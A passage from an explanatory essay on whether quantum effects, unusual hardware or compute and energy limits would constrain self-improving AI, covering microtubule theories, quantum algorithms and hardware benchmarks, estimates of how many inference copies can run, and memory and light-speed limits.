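| Time in a later version of the theory | 10^-7 |

The reply shows that Tegmark's figure for microtubules depends on what is supposed to be in superposition, but it is much weaker evidence that quantum states last long enough. Hagan and colleagues lengthened the decoherence time by eight or nine factors of ten. About seven of those come from the smaller separation, which they took from Penrose's unconfirmed theory of gravity. They also point out that Tegmark's derivation is valid only if decoherence is much faster than the other processes involved. Their longer times don't meet that condition, so the formula they used to calculate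 them may not apply.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives quantum states shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, while experiments show the opposite. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later analysis of the dispute, found a mistake in the critics' treatment of temperature.

### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

Recent experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules, but not quantum computation. Most of them concern tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) predicted that more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule could together emit light faster than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. Consistent with this, they found that assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share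 of the light than loose tubulin did.

The effect is probably small in realistic conditions. In *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, Gassab and Craddock (2026) repeated the calculation with molecules that shift and bend, as real ones do, instead of a perfectly regular structure. The strongest superradiance dropped substantially, and assembly into microtubules raised the predicted light yield by only about 5%.

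Gassab and Craddock also measured the yield, using tubulin from pigs. At one ultraviolet wavelength, it rose by 6% to 47% when the tubulin assembled into microtubules, depending on how they corrected for scattered light. At a second wavelength, which is more specific to tryptophan, the change ranged from a 59% fall to a 13% rise, so they couldn't say whether assembly had any effect. They aimed to engineer microtubules for biotechnology and made no claim about thinking.

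In other test-tube work that Ma and Wang review, energy from ultraviolet light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule and persisted for about 10^-8 seconds. This was further than the usual non-quantum account easily explains, and anaesthetics shortened the distance. But there is very little ultraviolet light inside the skull, and 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, while the theory requires billions of units to share a state.

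If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay it. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave rats such a drug and then an anaesthetic gas in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on their backs. *Conscious active inference II* reports this as a large effect, about 1.9 standard deviations, and cites a study in mice that also found that such drugs interact with the anaesthetic.

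These results make it more likely that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but they don't show whether that role is quantum. Microtubules carry supplies along neurons and help them keep their shape. A drug that affects microtubules could therefore change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic without any quantum computation.

Wiest (2025), a supporter of the theory, says in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that there is direct evidence of a large entangled state (a quantum state shared between many parts) in the living human brain. But *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review of the field, finds that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living brain, and that long-lived quantum states at body temperature still lack support. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*,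 is sympathetic to the theory but calls the link to consciousness unproven. He wants researchers to directly measure decoherence times (how long quantum states last) in microtubules before they discuss what those states might do.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's replies

In 2011, before any of these experiments, Loosemore and Goertzel gave three replies to the worry that human-level intelligence might require quantum computing.

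They began by saying there was no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer, which is still true. They slightly overstated how unlikely quantum behaviour is in something so large and wet, since living things do use some quantum effects. Scholes and Fleming (2026), in *What is quantum biology?*, give the example of enzymes in which hydrogen nuclei pass through an energy barrier instead of over it. In photosynthesis, energy can spread over several molecules like a wave. But these effects involve a few particles or molecules, and Scholes and Fleming say that the proposed role of microtubules in consciousness "awaits experimental verification".

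Loosemore and Goertzel then argued that even if the brain did use quantum computing, a machine could be as intelligent without it, because there are often several ways to solve the same problem. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since for some problems the best known non-quantum method is vastly slower than a quantum one. If people were good at such problems, that would suggest that brains had a quantum advantage. But people are very bad at the most famous example, finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has identified an intellectual task that people do well and that seems to need a quantum computer.

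Their last reply, which they called "the killer counterargument", was that if intelligence did require quantum computing, the need for suitable hardware would only delay an intelligence explosion "a little", and engineers were already working on that hardware. The delay might be longer than they suggested. In the original version of Penrose and Hameroff's theory, about 20 billion tubulins share a quantum state, and each may act as a qubit. No existing quantum computer has close to that many qubits. The reply is still sound in principle, because a need for quantum computers is an engineering problem.

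A quantum computer would not overcome Penrose's objection, which is that human thought is uncomputable. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer given enough time, so no quantum computer, however large, can compute something that is uncomputable for an ordinary one. If Penrose is right, engineers would need a device that uses physics nobody has yet discovered. Brains are physical objects, so people might eventually build such a device, but someone would have to discover the physics first, and there is no way to estimate how long that would take.

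Loosemore and Goertzel dealt with Penrose's stronger claim separately. They called the idea of computing with quantum gravity "blue-sky speculation". They thought the strongest versions, which hold that thought exceeds all ordinary computation, came close to "mysticism", because arguably no set of scientific data could confirm or refute them.

A person produces only a finite number of answers in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. So no record of what people have said or proved could show that their thinking was uncomputable. Lucas replied that his argument concerns what people could do in principle, but nobody can observe that.

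Parts of the physics are testable, so calling it "mysticism" is unfair. The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a theory of collapse similar to Penrose's, in which the process gives off radiation. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* reports that experimenters looked for the radiation and ruled his version out. Penrose's version doesn't predict radiation, so the experiments didn't rule it out.

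### Mathematics on ordinary chips

AlphaEvolve, which runs on ordinary chips, found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with one fewer multiplication than Strassen's 1969 method. Mathematical insight was Penrose's chief example of something computers can't do.

This refutes the claim that only a brain or a machine with quantum hardware can find new mathematics. It is weaker evidence about insight. Penrose could attribute the result to search, because AlphaEvolve altered one program after another and tested each against a measure of success that people had defined.

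An AI's discovery of a mathematical method doesn't refute the conclusion of the Lucas-Penrose argument. A computer could always have found the method in principle, because a program that tried every possible method in order of length would eventually reach it, though not in any practical amount of time. Penrose claims that no single algorithm covers everything mathematicians can come to know, and no number of individual discoveries can test that claim. The argument fails because of its assumption about consistency, whether or not AI can do mathematics.

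AlphaEvolve's language model learned from what human mathematicians wrote, so Penrose could also say that AlphaEvolve borrowed its insight from them. That is partly true, as it is of every mathematics student, but AlphaEvolve couldn't simply copy a new method from old texts.

AlphaEvolve resembles Penrose's own picture of a mathematician, who makes mistakes but can correct them by a stricter standard. Its language model proposes programs, many of them bad, and the evaluator rejects those that fail. A proof checker can likewise reject written proofs that contain errors. The checker has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove, but it can still check new mathematics.

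An intelligence explosion depends only on whether computers can do AI research, which doesn't require recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence. Even if Penrose were right that some human understanding is uncomputable, he would still have to show that AI research needs that understanding. AI running on ordinary chips is already speeding up this research.

### Biological views of the mind

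Some thinkers have reasons unrelated to quantum physics for doubting that silicon can have a mind. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. He thought understanding depends on the biological powers of the brain.

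The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. In his account, experience arises from the brain constantly predicting and regulating the body, and a computer has no metabolism to maintain. He also stresses that intelligence and consciousness are different, so making AI more intelligent won't necessarily make it conscious.

Both views concern what it takes to understand or to feel, and they could be true without limiting what a machine can accomplish. In Searle's thought experiment, the room gives perfect answers. A simulated calculation gives the right result, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. A system with no inner life could therefore still produce a valid proof or a better training method. Quantum theories also have no advantage in explaining consciousness. As Chalmers argued in response to Penrose, it is no clearer why quantum events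 in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

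## Whether quantum or other unusual computers would speed up self-improvement

A quantum computer might speed up recursive self-improvement even if intelligence doesn't require one. It could make AI systems cheaper to train or run, shorten the search for better designs, or help engineers invent better chips. Whether it would do so depends on how well suited it is to these tasks.

Qubits can be in a superposition of every possible answer, which many popular accounts, including People's Daily's *从实验室到产业化，量子计算离我们还有多远* (2026), describe as trying many possibilities at once. But measuring the qubits returns only one answer, at random. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves do, so that the measurement probably returns a right one. For most problems, nobody knows how to do this well enough to gain much.

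### Large speed-ups and modest ones

The best-known quantum algorithm factors large numbers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this by finding how often a certain sequence repeats, because repetition makes the waves in the computation reinforce each other. The advantage over the best known ordinary methods grows enormously with the length of the number. This threatens widely used encryption, but AI research doesn't involve factoring large numbers.

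The other large speed-up is in simulating molecules and materials, which are themselves quantum systems. A quantum computer can represent n particles with a number of qubits roughly proportional to n, instead of the 2^n numbers an ordinary computer may need. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), a quantum computer can efficiently cool a simulated system until no small change lowers its energy, but finding the lowest possible energy is probably hard even for a quantum computer.

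The gain is much smaller for searching. If an AI has to find the one working option among 10^12, with no clue where to look, an ordinary computer may have to check all of them. Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs only about the square root of that number, or 10^6 quantum steps, ignoring a constant factor. If the ordinary machine checks 10^9 options per second and an error-corrected quantum machine performs 10^3 steps per second, both take about 1,000 seconds.

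The owner of the ordinary machine can then split the search among 1,000 machines and finish in one second. Splitting it among 1,000 quantum computers helps less, because each would need about 32,000 steps, or 32 seconds, to search its 10^9 options.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a general formula for the running time at which a quantum computer breaks even:

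T = t_Q × (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

Here t_Q is the time one step takes on the quantum computer, t_C is the time one step takes on the ordinary computer, and S is the speed-up from running ordinary processors in parallel. The exponent d describes the quantum advantage. For Grover's algorithm d is 2, because an ordinary computer needs the square of the number of steps a quantum computer needs. If a quantum step takes a thousandth of a second, an ordinary step takes a billionth of a second, and there is only one ordinary processor, then T is the 1,000 seconds in the example.

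Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated that even a very simple check would take an error-corrected quantum computer 17 thousandths of a second, compared with 33 billionths of a second on one ordinary processor. The quantum computer would then break even with one processor after 2.4 hours, and with 3,000 processors after most of a year. If d were 4 instead of 2, the same formula gives a break-even time of about 1.4 seconds against one processor. The size of the speed-up therefore matters far more than any likely improvement in the machine. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a finance study, is less pessimistic about the overheads but also concludes that square-root speed-ups are unlikely to give an advantage on early error-corrected machines.

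Grover's algorithm is especially poorly suited to searching for better AI designs. The quantum computer has to carry out each check itself, while in superposition, and checking a training method usually means training a model. If there were 10,000 methods to compare, Grover's algorithm would cut the number of training runs to about 100. But if the quantum computer carried out each operation a million times more slowly, as in the example, the search would still take 10,000 times longer than on an ordinary computer.

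Most other AI work gets neither kind of speed-up. There is no known quantum shortcut for writing code, collecting data, choosing research questions or training a large language model. A quantum computer can run any ordinary program, including a neural network, but without a quantum shortcut it would be very slow and expensive.

### Why machine learning is a hard case

Researchers had high hopes for quantum machine learning because of a 2009 quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, which are common in statistics and machine learning. Under the right conditions, its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in his 2015 article "Read the fine print" how much this speedup depends on those conditions.

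A quantum computer has to load data before it can process it. Reading a trillion numbers takes about a trillion steps, which cancels the advantage of an algorithm that needs only a few thousand. Many proposals assume a quantum random-access memory, which would let the computer look up many entries in superposition. Nobody has built a large one, and Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to keep it working could often solve the original problem directly.

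Getting the answer out is just as difficult. Forty qubits can represent about a trillion numbers, but measuring them yields only forty bits. The algorithm is therefore useful for finding one overall property of the solution, but not for obtaining all trillion numbers, such as the weights of a trained model.

Quantum versions of neural networks can also be hard to train, because the signal that shows how to adjust their settings can shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*). Researchers can design networks that avoid this, but ordinary computers can often simulate those networks efficiently, so there is little reason to run them on a quantum computer.

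Sometimes an apparent exponential quantum advantage turns out not to exist. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers exponentially faster than any ordinary method then known. The physicist John Preskill, in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), called it a significant speed-up for a real application of machine learning, but warned that nobody had a convincing argument that an ordinary computer couldn't match it. Later that year, Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, tried to find such an argument and instead found an ordinary algorithm that was only polynomially slower.

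In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), Tang showed that most of the supposed advantage of Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm came from the way its data was stored. Their algorithm assumed that customers' preferences were already stored in a special structure. Tang showed that a similar structure lets an ordinary computer sample entries at random, favoring the most informative ones, and that a small sample is enough for a good recommendation.

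Tang's method doesn't rule out every advantage of quantum machine learning. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* that algorithms like Tang's work well only on very large datasets with a few simple underlying patterns. Real datasets are often less simple, and quantum algorithms might handle some of them better.

### The best recent learning result

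Zhao and colleagues have since found a way around the loading problem, at least for some tasks. Their algorithm reads one piece of data at a time, uses it to rotate the quantum state by a tiny amount, and discards it. After enough samples, the rotations add up to a usable summary of the whole dataset, without the computer having to store the data. They proved that, for the hardest datasets, an ordinary computer that also reads data one piece at a time needs exponentially more memory to do as well. Unlike the recommendation speed-up, this advantage can't disappear when someone finds a better ordinary algorithm.

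They also applied the method to real data, including film reviews to be sorted into positive and negative. In numerical simulations, a quantum computer with fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits matched ordinary methods that stored between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers. Even at the top of that range, the ordinary methods stored fewer than 60 million numbers, which would take up less than about 240 megabytes and fit in a cheap phone's memory. The advantage would matter only for far larger datasets.

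The quantum computer also saves memory, not time. It still has to read all the data, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may finish sooner. Their proofs cover classification, finding the main patterns in data, and solving linear equations, but not training a language model. AI companies would welcome using less memory, but this method doesn't yet apply to the systems they build.

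Tomašev and colleagues also describe a 2025 result in which researchers identified a class of data-generating models that a quantum computer can train and run efficiently. An ordinary computer can't reproduce these models' output in any practical time, but nobody has found a useful dataset that requires such a model.

### Quantum hardware in 2026

Quantum computers are improving quickly but are still far too small for useful work of this kind. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest computation that several leading machines could complete reliably. They compared the results with the computation needed to break a common form of encryption, or to calculate an energy level of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser.

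| Machine or task | Operations in one computation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Quantinuum Helios, error-corrected | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to break 2048-bit RSA encryption in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco in five days | 340 million | 800 |

The best machine falls short by a factor of more than 100,000. Proctor and colleagues calculate that without error correction, the gap wouldn't close until sometime between 2050 and 2070 on present trends. Progress should be much faster in the long run with error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones so the machine can detect and repair errors. For now, the drawbacks of error correction outweigh its benefits in this test, which is why the error-corrected version of Helios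 scored only 40.

A second experiment on Helios is more encouraging. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit in groups of 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits. Each increase in size made errors about 12 times rarer, and the largest group had about five errors per million rounds of correction. If the trend continued for three more increases, to about 250 physical qubits, there would be about three errors per billion rounds. Simulating FeMoco needs about 1,460 logical qubits, which at that size would require some 370,000 physical qubits, and Helios has 98. The projected error rate is rough because the largest group failed only three times in 29,000 runs. The experiment also tested only storing information, which is easier than computing with it.

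Quantum computers can already beat ordinary ones at specially chosen tasks. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago reported a computation with 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes and was out of reach for leading methods on ordinary computers. It wasn't an AI task: the machine drew random samples from a complicated distribution, in a way that let the researchers check its accuracy. The machine used more qubits than the 60 in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, but it performed only about 3,000 of the main logical operations, and Zhao and colleagues' algorithm needs at least one of these for every piece of data it reads.

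### Better materials, and AI that builds quantum computers

Quantum computers are more likely to help AI indirectly, through chemistry and physics. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, list fusion energy, batteries and drugs as areas where they have worked out how simulation could help. Better simulations might also lead to materials for faster or cooler chips. But they wrote that, as of December 2025, no quantum computer had shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence.

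People's Daily reports that in May 2026, IBM and its partners simulated a protein system of 12,635 atoms by combining a quantum computer with a supercomputer. Because the two machines shared the work, this doesn't show that the quantum part beat ordinary methods. An accurate simulation is also only an early step towards a product. A new chip material, for example, would still have to go through years of testing and manufacturing. *From Promise to Practice* (2026), which uses chemistry as its main example, argues that making quantum speed-ups useful to industry has been harder than early accounts suggested.

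Quantum computers also face competition from ordinary AI. *Quantum machine learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, explains that an ordinary model with enough training data can sometimes match or beat a quantum one, even when the underlying calculation is too hard for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer might therefore simulate a few thousand molecules, and an AI on ordinary chips could learn from the results to predict the rest. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that such training data will be quantum computers' first practical contribution to AI. The data would make AI better at chemistry, but it is unclear whether it would help with AI research.

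So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than quantum computing has helped AI. Error correction needs a decoder, a program that identifies errors from a stream of measurements and must keep up with the quantum computer. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network, does this very accurately. Lavasani and colleagues tested two neural networks that ran about ten times faster than the Helios quantum computer required, but errors fell only seven- or eightfold with each increase in size, compared with twelvefold for the best slower decoder. AI also helps to design error-correcting codes and tune the laser and microwave pulses that control qubits.

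Tomašev and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which AI and quantum computing improve each other. To speed up self-improvement, both effects would have to be strong. AI could bring quantum computers years earlier and still gain little from them, because they would be good at chemistry and code-breaking rather than at improving AI.

### Cheaper ways to do the same arithmetic

As a fallback, Loosemore and Goertzel proposed that an AI could find hardware that runs it a thousand times faster. Quantum computers are poor candidates because their basic operations are slower than those of ordinary chips. Several other kinds of hardware are designed more directly for the arithmetic in neural networks. Ordinary chips use much of their time and energy moving weights between memory and processor, and most of these alternatives are designed to avoid this.

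Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, such as keeping memory beside the processing units or leaving units idle until a signal arrives. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of its brain-inspired NorthPole chips. They produced each token in under a thousandth of a second and together used less than 700 watts, about as much as one high-end AI chip. But the model was far smaller than those of leading AI companies, and IBM had trained it on ordinary hardware.

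Analog chips compute with continuous electrical quantities instead of ones and zeros. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the weight, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of components multiplies a whole matrix at once without moving the weights. In 2023, IBM researchers used five such chips for a speech recognition network with 45 million weights, and it was almost as accurate as the software version. Noise is a weakness because small errors in the currents build up from layer to layer, and training usually needs more precision than running a finished model. Converting signals between analog and digital form also uses up part of the energy saved.

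Optical chips do the multiplication with light, which can carry many signals at once and loses little energy. In 2025, the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor could run standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games almost as accurately as ordinary chips. It performed about 65 trillion operations per second on roughly 80 watts. Nvidia's H100, an ordinary chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion on 700 watts, which is more operations per watt. The optical processor was an early prototype and didn't yet save energy, which is the main reason to build one.

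Thermodynamic chips use the random jitter that heat causes in any circuit. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress this noise, and then more energy to generate artificial random numbers for programs that need them. In 2025, the company Extropic modelled a future device on a small benchmark and estimated that it could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than an ordinary AI chip. Another company, Normal Computing, built an eight-cell prototype that could invert small matrices. Neither result is close to running a large language model.

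None of these four technologies changes what can be computed. An ideal analog machine with infinitely precise currents could in theory compute things an ordinary computer can't, but noise limits every real one to a finite number of digits. The four technologies also don't offer a speedup that keeps growing with the size of the problem, as Shor's algorithm does. They could, however, reduce the time or energy each operation takes.

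A lower cost could still matter a great deal. By the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, a new chip that let a company train with ten times the compute for the same money and power would yield a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This would be a one-time gain, however, and another would require another new generation of chips.

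## How much ordinary hardware is needed, and how far it can be pushed

Without a breakthrough in unusual hardware, self-improving AI will have to run on fairly ordinary chips. Loosemore and Goertzel thought the early pace of an intelligence explosion would depend on how many of these chips one AI needed. If the first human-level AI needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort could build perhaps hundreds of them, but probably not a million in a couple of years. The explosion would then start slowly because few copies of the AI could run. If the AI needed only modest hardware, the explosion would start "at full speed".

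They thought the slow case would only delay progress, because hardware would get cheaper, more copies would run, and those copies would help make hardware cheaper still.

### Training a model and running it

Training a leading AI model today can use 100,000 chips or more, while running the finished model takes far fewer. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model. Loosemore and Goertzel treated these two hardware requirements as a single amount.

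*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) estimates the second requirement from prices. Lockwood, an engineer who helped run training clusters at Microsoft, assumes that OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost 15 times as much per token, so he infers that it needed about 120 GPUs.

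One set of weights also serves many users at once, so a "running copy" is a share of a larger machine. The smallest machine worth using can still be fairly big. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used at least 320 GPUs to generate text with its V3 model, according to a quote from the company in a comment in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

Chan and colleagues used OpenAI's token output to estimate how many AI researchers it could run, and the same method works for the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. The rack can produce about 400,000 tokens per second if the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each request. Users typically get about 35 tokens per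 second from such a model, so the rack can run about 11,000 copies at that speed.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of GB200 chips and their successor, the GB300. These made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The number of copies they could run depends heavily on how much each one has to read:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all racks | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
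|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last two rows are closer to the work of an AI researcher, which requires keeping track of code, papers and experimental results. Kimi K2.6 was also weaker than the best models of its time and probably smaller than most of them, so the same racks would run fewer copies of a leading model.

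Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar calculation for all the AI chips that manufacturers could build with the fast memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their estimate for the strongest models as 33 to 171 million agents at once, which would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye count hours of work and note that its quality varies. No single company owns all these chips, and companies also need many of them for training and experiments.

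The slow case would require an AI very different from today's. If one copy of the first human-level AI needed 100,000 GPUs, the 3.4 million GPUs in those 48,000 racks could run only 34 copies. An AI might need that many GPUs if its ability came from making thousands of parallel attempts at every problem. But Epoch AI found, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI that was 1,000 times too expensive to copy widely would become affordable in about two years and eight months. The trend may not hold for AI research, but it supports Loosemore and Goertzel's view that a supercomputer requirement would mainly delay the start.

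### Estimates from the brain

Before anyone could measure what a capable AI needs, people often estimated it from the brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a report on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular brain in software. They found that the required computing power depends on how much biological detail matters:

| What the computer has to simulate | Operations per second |
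|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their firing | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not the computer worked like a brain. He thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

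An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a GB200 rack performs up to 7 × 10^17 lower-precision operations per second. Carlsmith's range therefore runs from a single chip to about 1,400 racks, which is too wide to decide between Loosemore and Goertzel's two cases.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computing power as an upper bound and concludes that a gaming GPU would probably be plenty for an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. It estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) hold at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which is one fortieth of the size of Kimi K2.6.

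But the brain's computing power is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs only if someone knows an algorithm as good as the brain's. Nobody does, and a worse algorithm could need far more computing power. A brain that performed 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 in its first thirty years, whereas the largest AI training runs use more than 10^26. The brain's computing power can also be far more than a task needs, since a pocket calculator beats any person at long division with a tiny fraction of it.

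Estimates of this kind were also used to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom compared the brain's capacity with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. One H100 is more than 600 times as fast. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip has had enough raw power to match the brain since 2022, but that tells us very little about what the software running on it can do.

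### Copying, sharing and "mortal" computation

Digital hardware suits self-improvement well because it keeps software separate from hardware. Any chip of the right kind can run the same weights and get practically the same results, so the knowledge survives when a chip fails. In 2022, Hinton contrasted this with what he called "mortal computation", in which knowledge works only in the particular hardware that learned it and is lost when that hardware fails. Brains work this way, as do analog devices that learn to exploit the quirks of their own components.

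Mortal hardware could use much less energy, because its maker wouldn't have to force every component to behave identically. The brain, for example, runs on about 20 watts. But a mortal machine can pass on what it has learned only by producing examples for another machine to imitate, as people do when they talk and write, and this is slow. A digital model can be copied directly. Copying the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 takes ten seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, which is common in AI data centres.

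Exact copying also makes experiments on an AI much cleaner than experiments on people, who can't be copied. A researcher can take two identical copies of an AI, change one and attribute any large difference in the results to the change. If the change does harm, the researcher still has the original.

Digital systems can also combine what separate copies learn. In the usual method of training on many chips, each copy of the model processes different data and computes an adjustment to the weights. At every step, all the copies apply the average of these adjustments, so each benefits from data it has never processed. This is why, in Lockwood's example, a training run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000.

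Copies of a finished model don't automatically share what they learn. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent records what it discovers during a project in its notes. Other copies can read the notes, but the discoveries become part of the weights only if someone trains the model on them.

The owner of a digital system can also choose its speed. A company can give each user a larger share of a rack to answer sooner, but it can then serve fewer users. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that users pay extra for such "fast modes", and that OpenAI and other laboratories are evaluating systems designed for speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its chips. Together they would do as much thinking as 50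 million copies at human speed, but each would finish a chain of reasoning in a fiftieth of the time.

The forecast assumes that humans think at about ten words per second. By that measure, an ordinary speed of 35 tokens per second is only two or three times human speed.

### Distance and the movement of data

That is surprisingly slow for hardware whose signals travel millions of times faster than the brain's. A fast nerve signal moves at about 100 metres per second, so it takes 2 milliseconds to cross 20 centimetres, a little more than the width of a brain. Light covers the same distance in 0.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

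Sandberg listed light-speed delays as a possible limit. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that evolution had to build brains from fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates, which leaves much room for improvement. Light speed would rule out a large speed-up only if the brain were close to two unrelated limits at once, which they considered an implausible coincidence.

The calculations mostly support Loosemore and Goertzel. Light in optical fibre travels about 400 kilometres in 2 milliseconds, so a machine could be that wide before its internal delays matched those of the brain. If the machine thought 1,000 times faster than a person, with delays taking up the same share of each thought, it could still be 400 metres wide, the size of a large data centre. At a million times human speed, the maximum would be 40 centimetres. Light speed would start to matter for a building-sized machine near the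 top of the range of speeds Loosemore and Goertzel were discussing, and at lower speeds for a machine spread over several sites.

Memory speed limits today's systems long before that. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the relevant weights from memory, which takes much longer than the calculation. For each token, Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights, or 16 gigabytes. For a single user, a GB200 rack running at its advertised speed needs less than one microsecond (a millionth of a second) to do the arithmetic but about 28 microseconds to read the weights, in which time light could travel more than eight kilometres.

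Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for everyone. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, going from 100 users to 870 on one rack makes each user's text appear about 30% more slowly but multiplies the total output by six. Beyond 870, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra users add nothing to the total. Very fast thinking is expensive because a copy running at top speed shares each reading of the weights with few others.

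Loosemore and Goertzel distinguished bandwidth between AI systems from bandwidth inside one. They weren't worried about bandwidth between systems, because a research project has many parts that separate systems can work on without constant contact. This fairly describes agents at work, but it is less true of training, where copies of the model have to exchange adjustments to every weight after each step. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, that is two terabytes per step.

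They took the second kind more seriously. They wrote that if an AI's working memory required everything to connect to everything else, its bandwidth needs could grow explosively and limit its depth of thought. Most current language models have a mild version of this problem. They compare each token they write with everything they have already read, so they have to keep a record of the earlier text in fast memory and consult it for every token. According to Epoch AI's figures, making the input 16 times as long cuts the output of the same chips by a factor of 40.

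Agents make the problem worse because they repeatedly reread their own work. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of what the agents read was text they had already seen, and storing it adds to a worsening shortage of memory chips. Better designs can shrink the stored record, and Kimi K2.6 already compresses it, which greatly reduces data movement but requires more arithmetic.

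### The energy limit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

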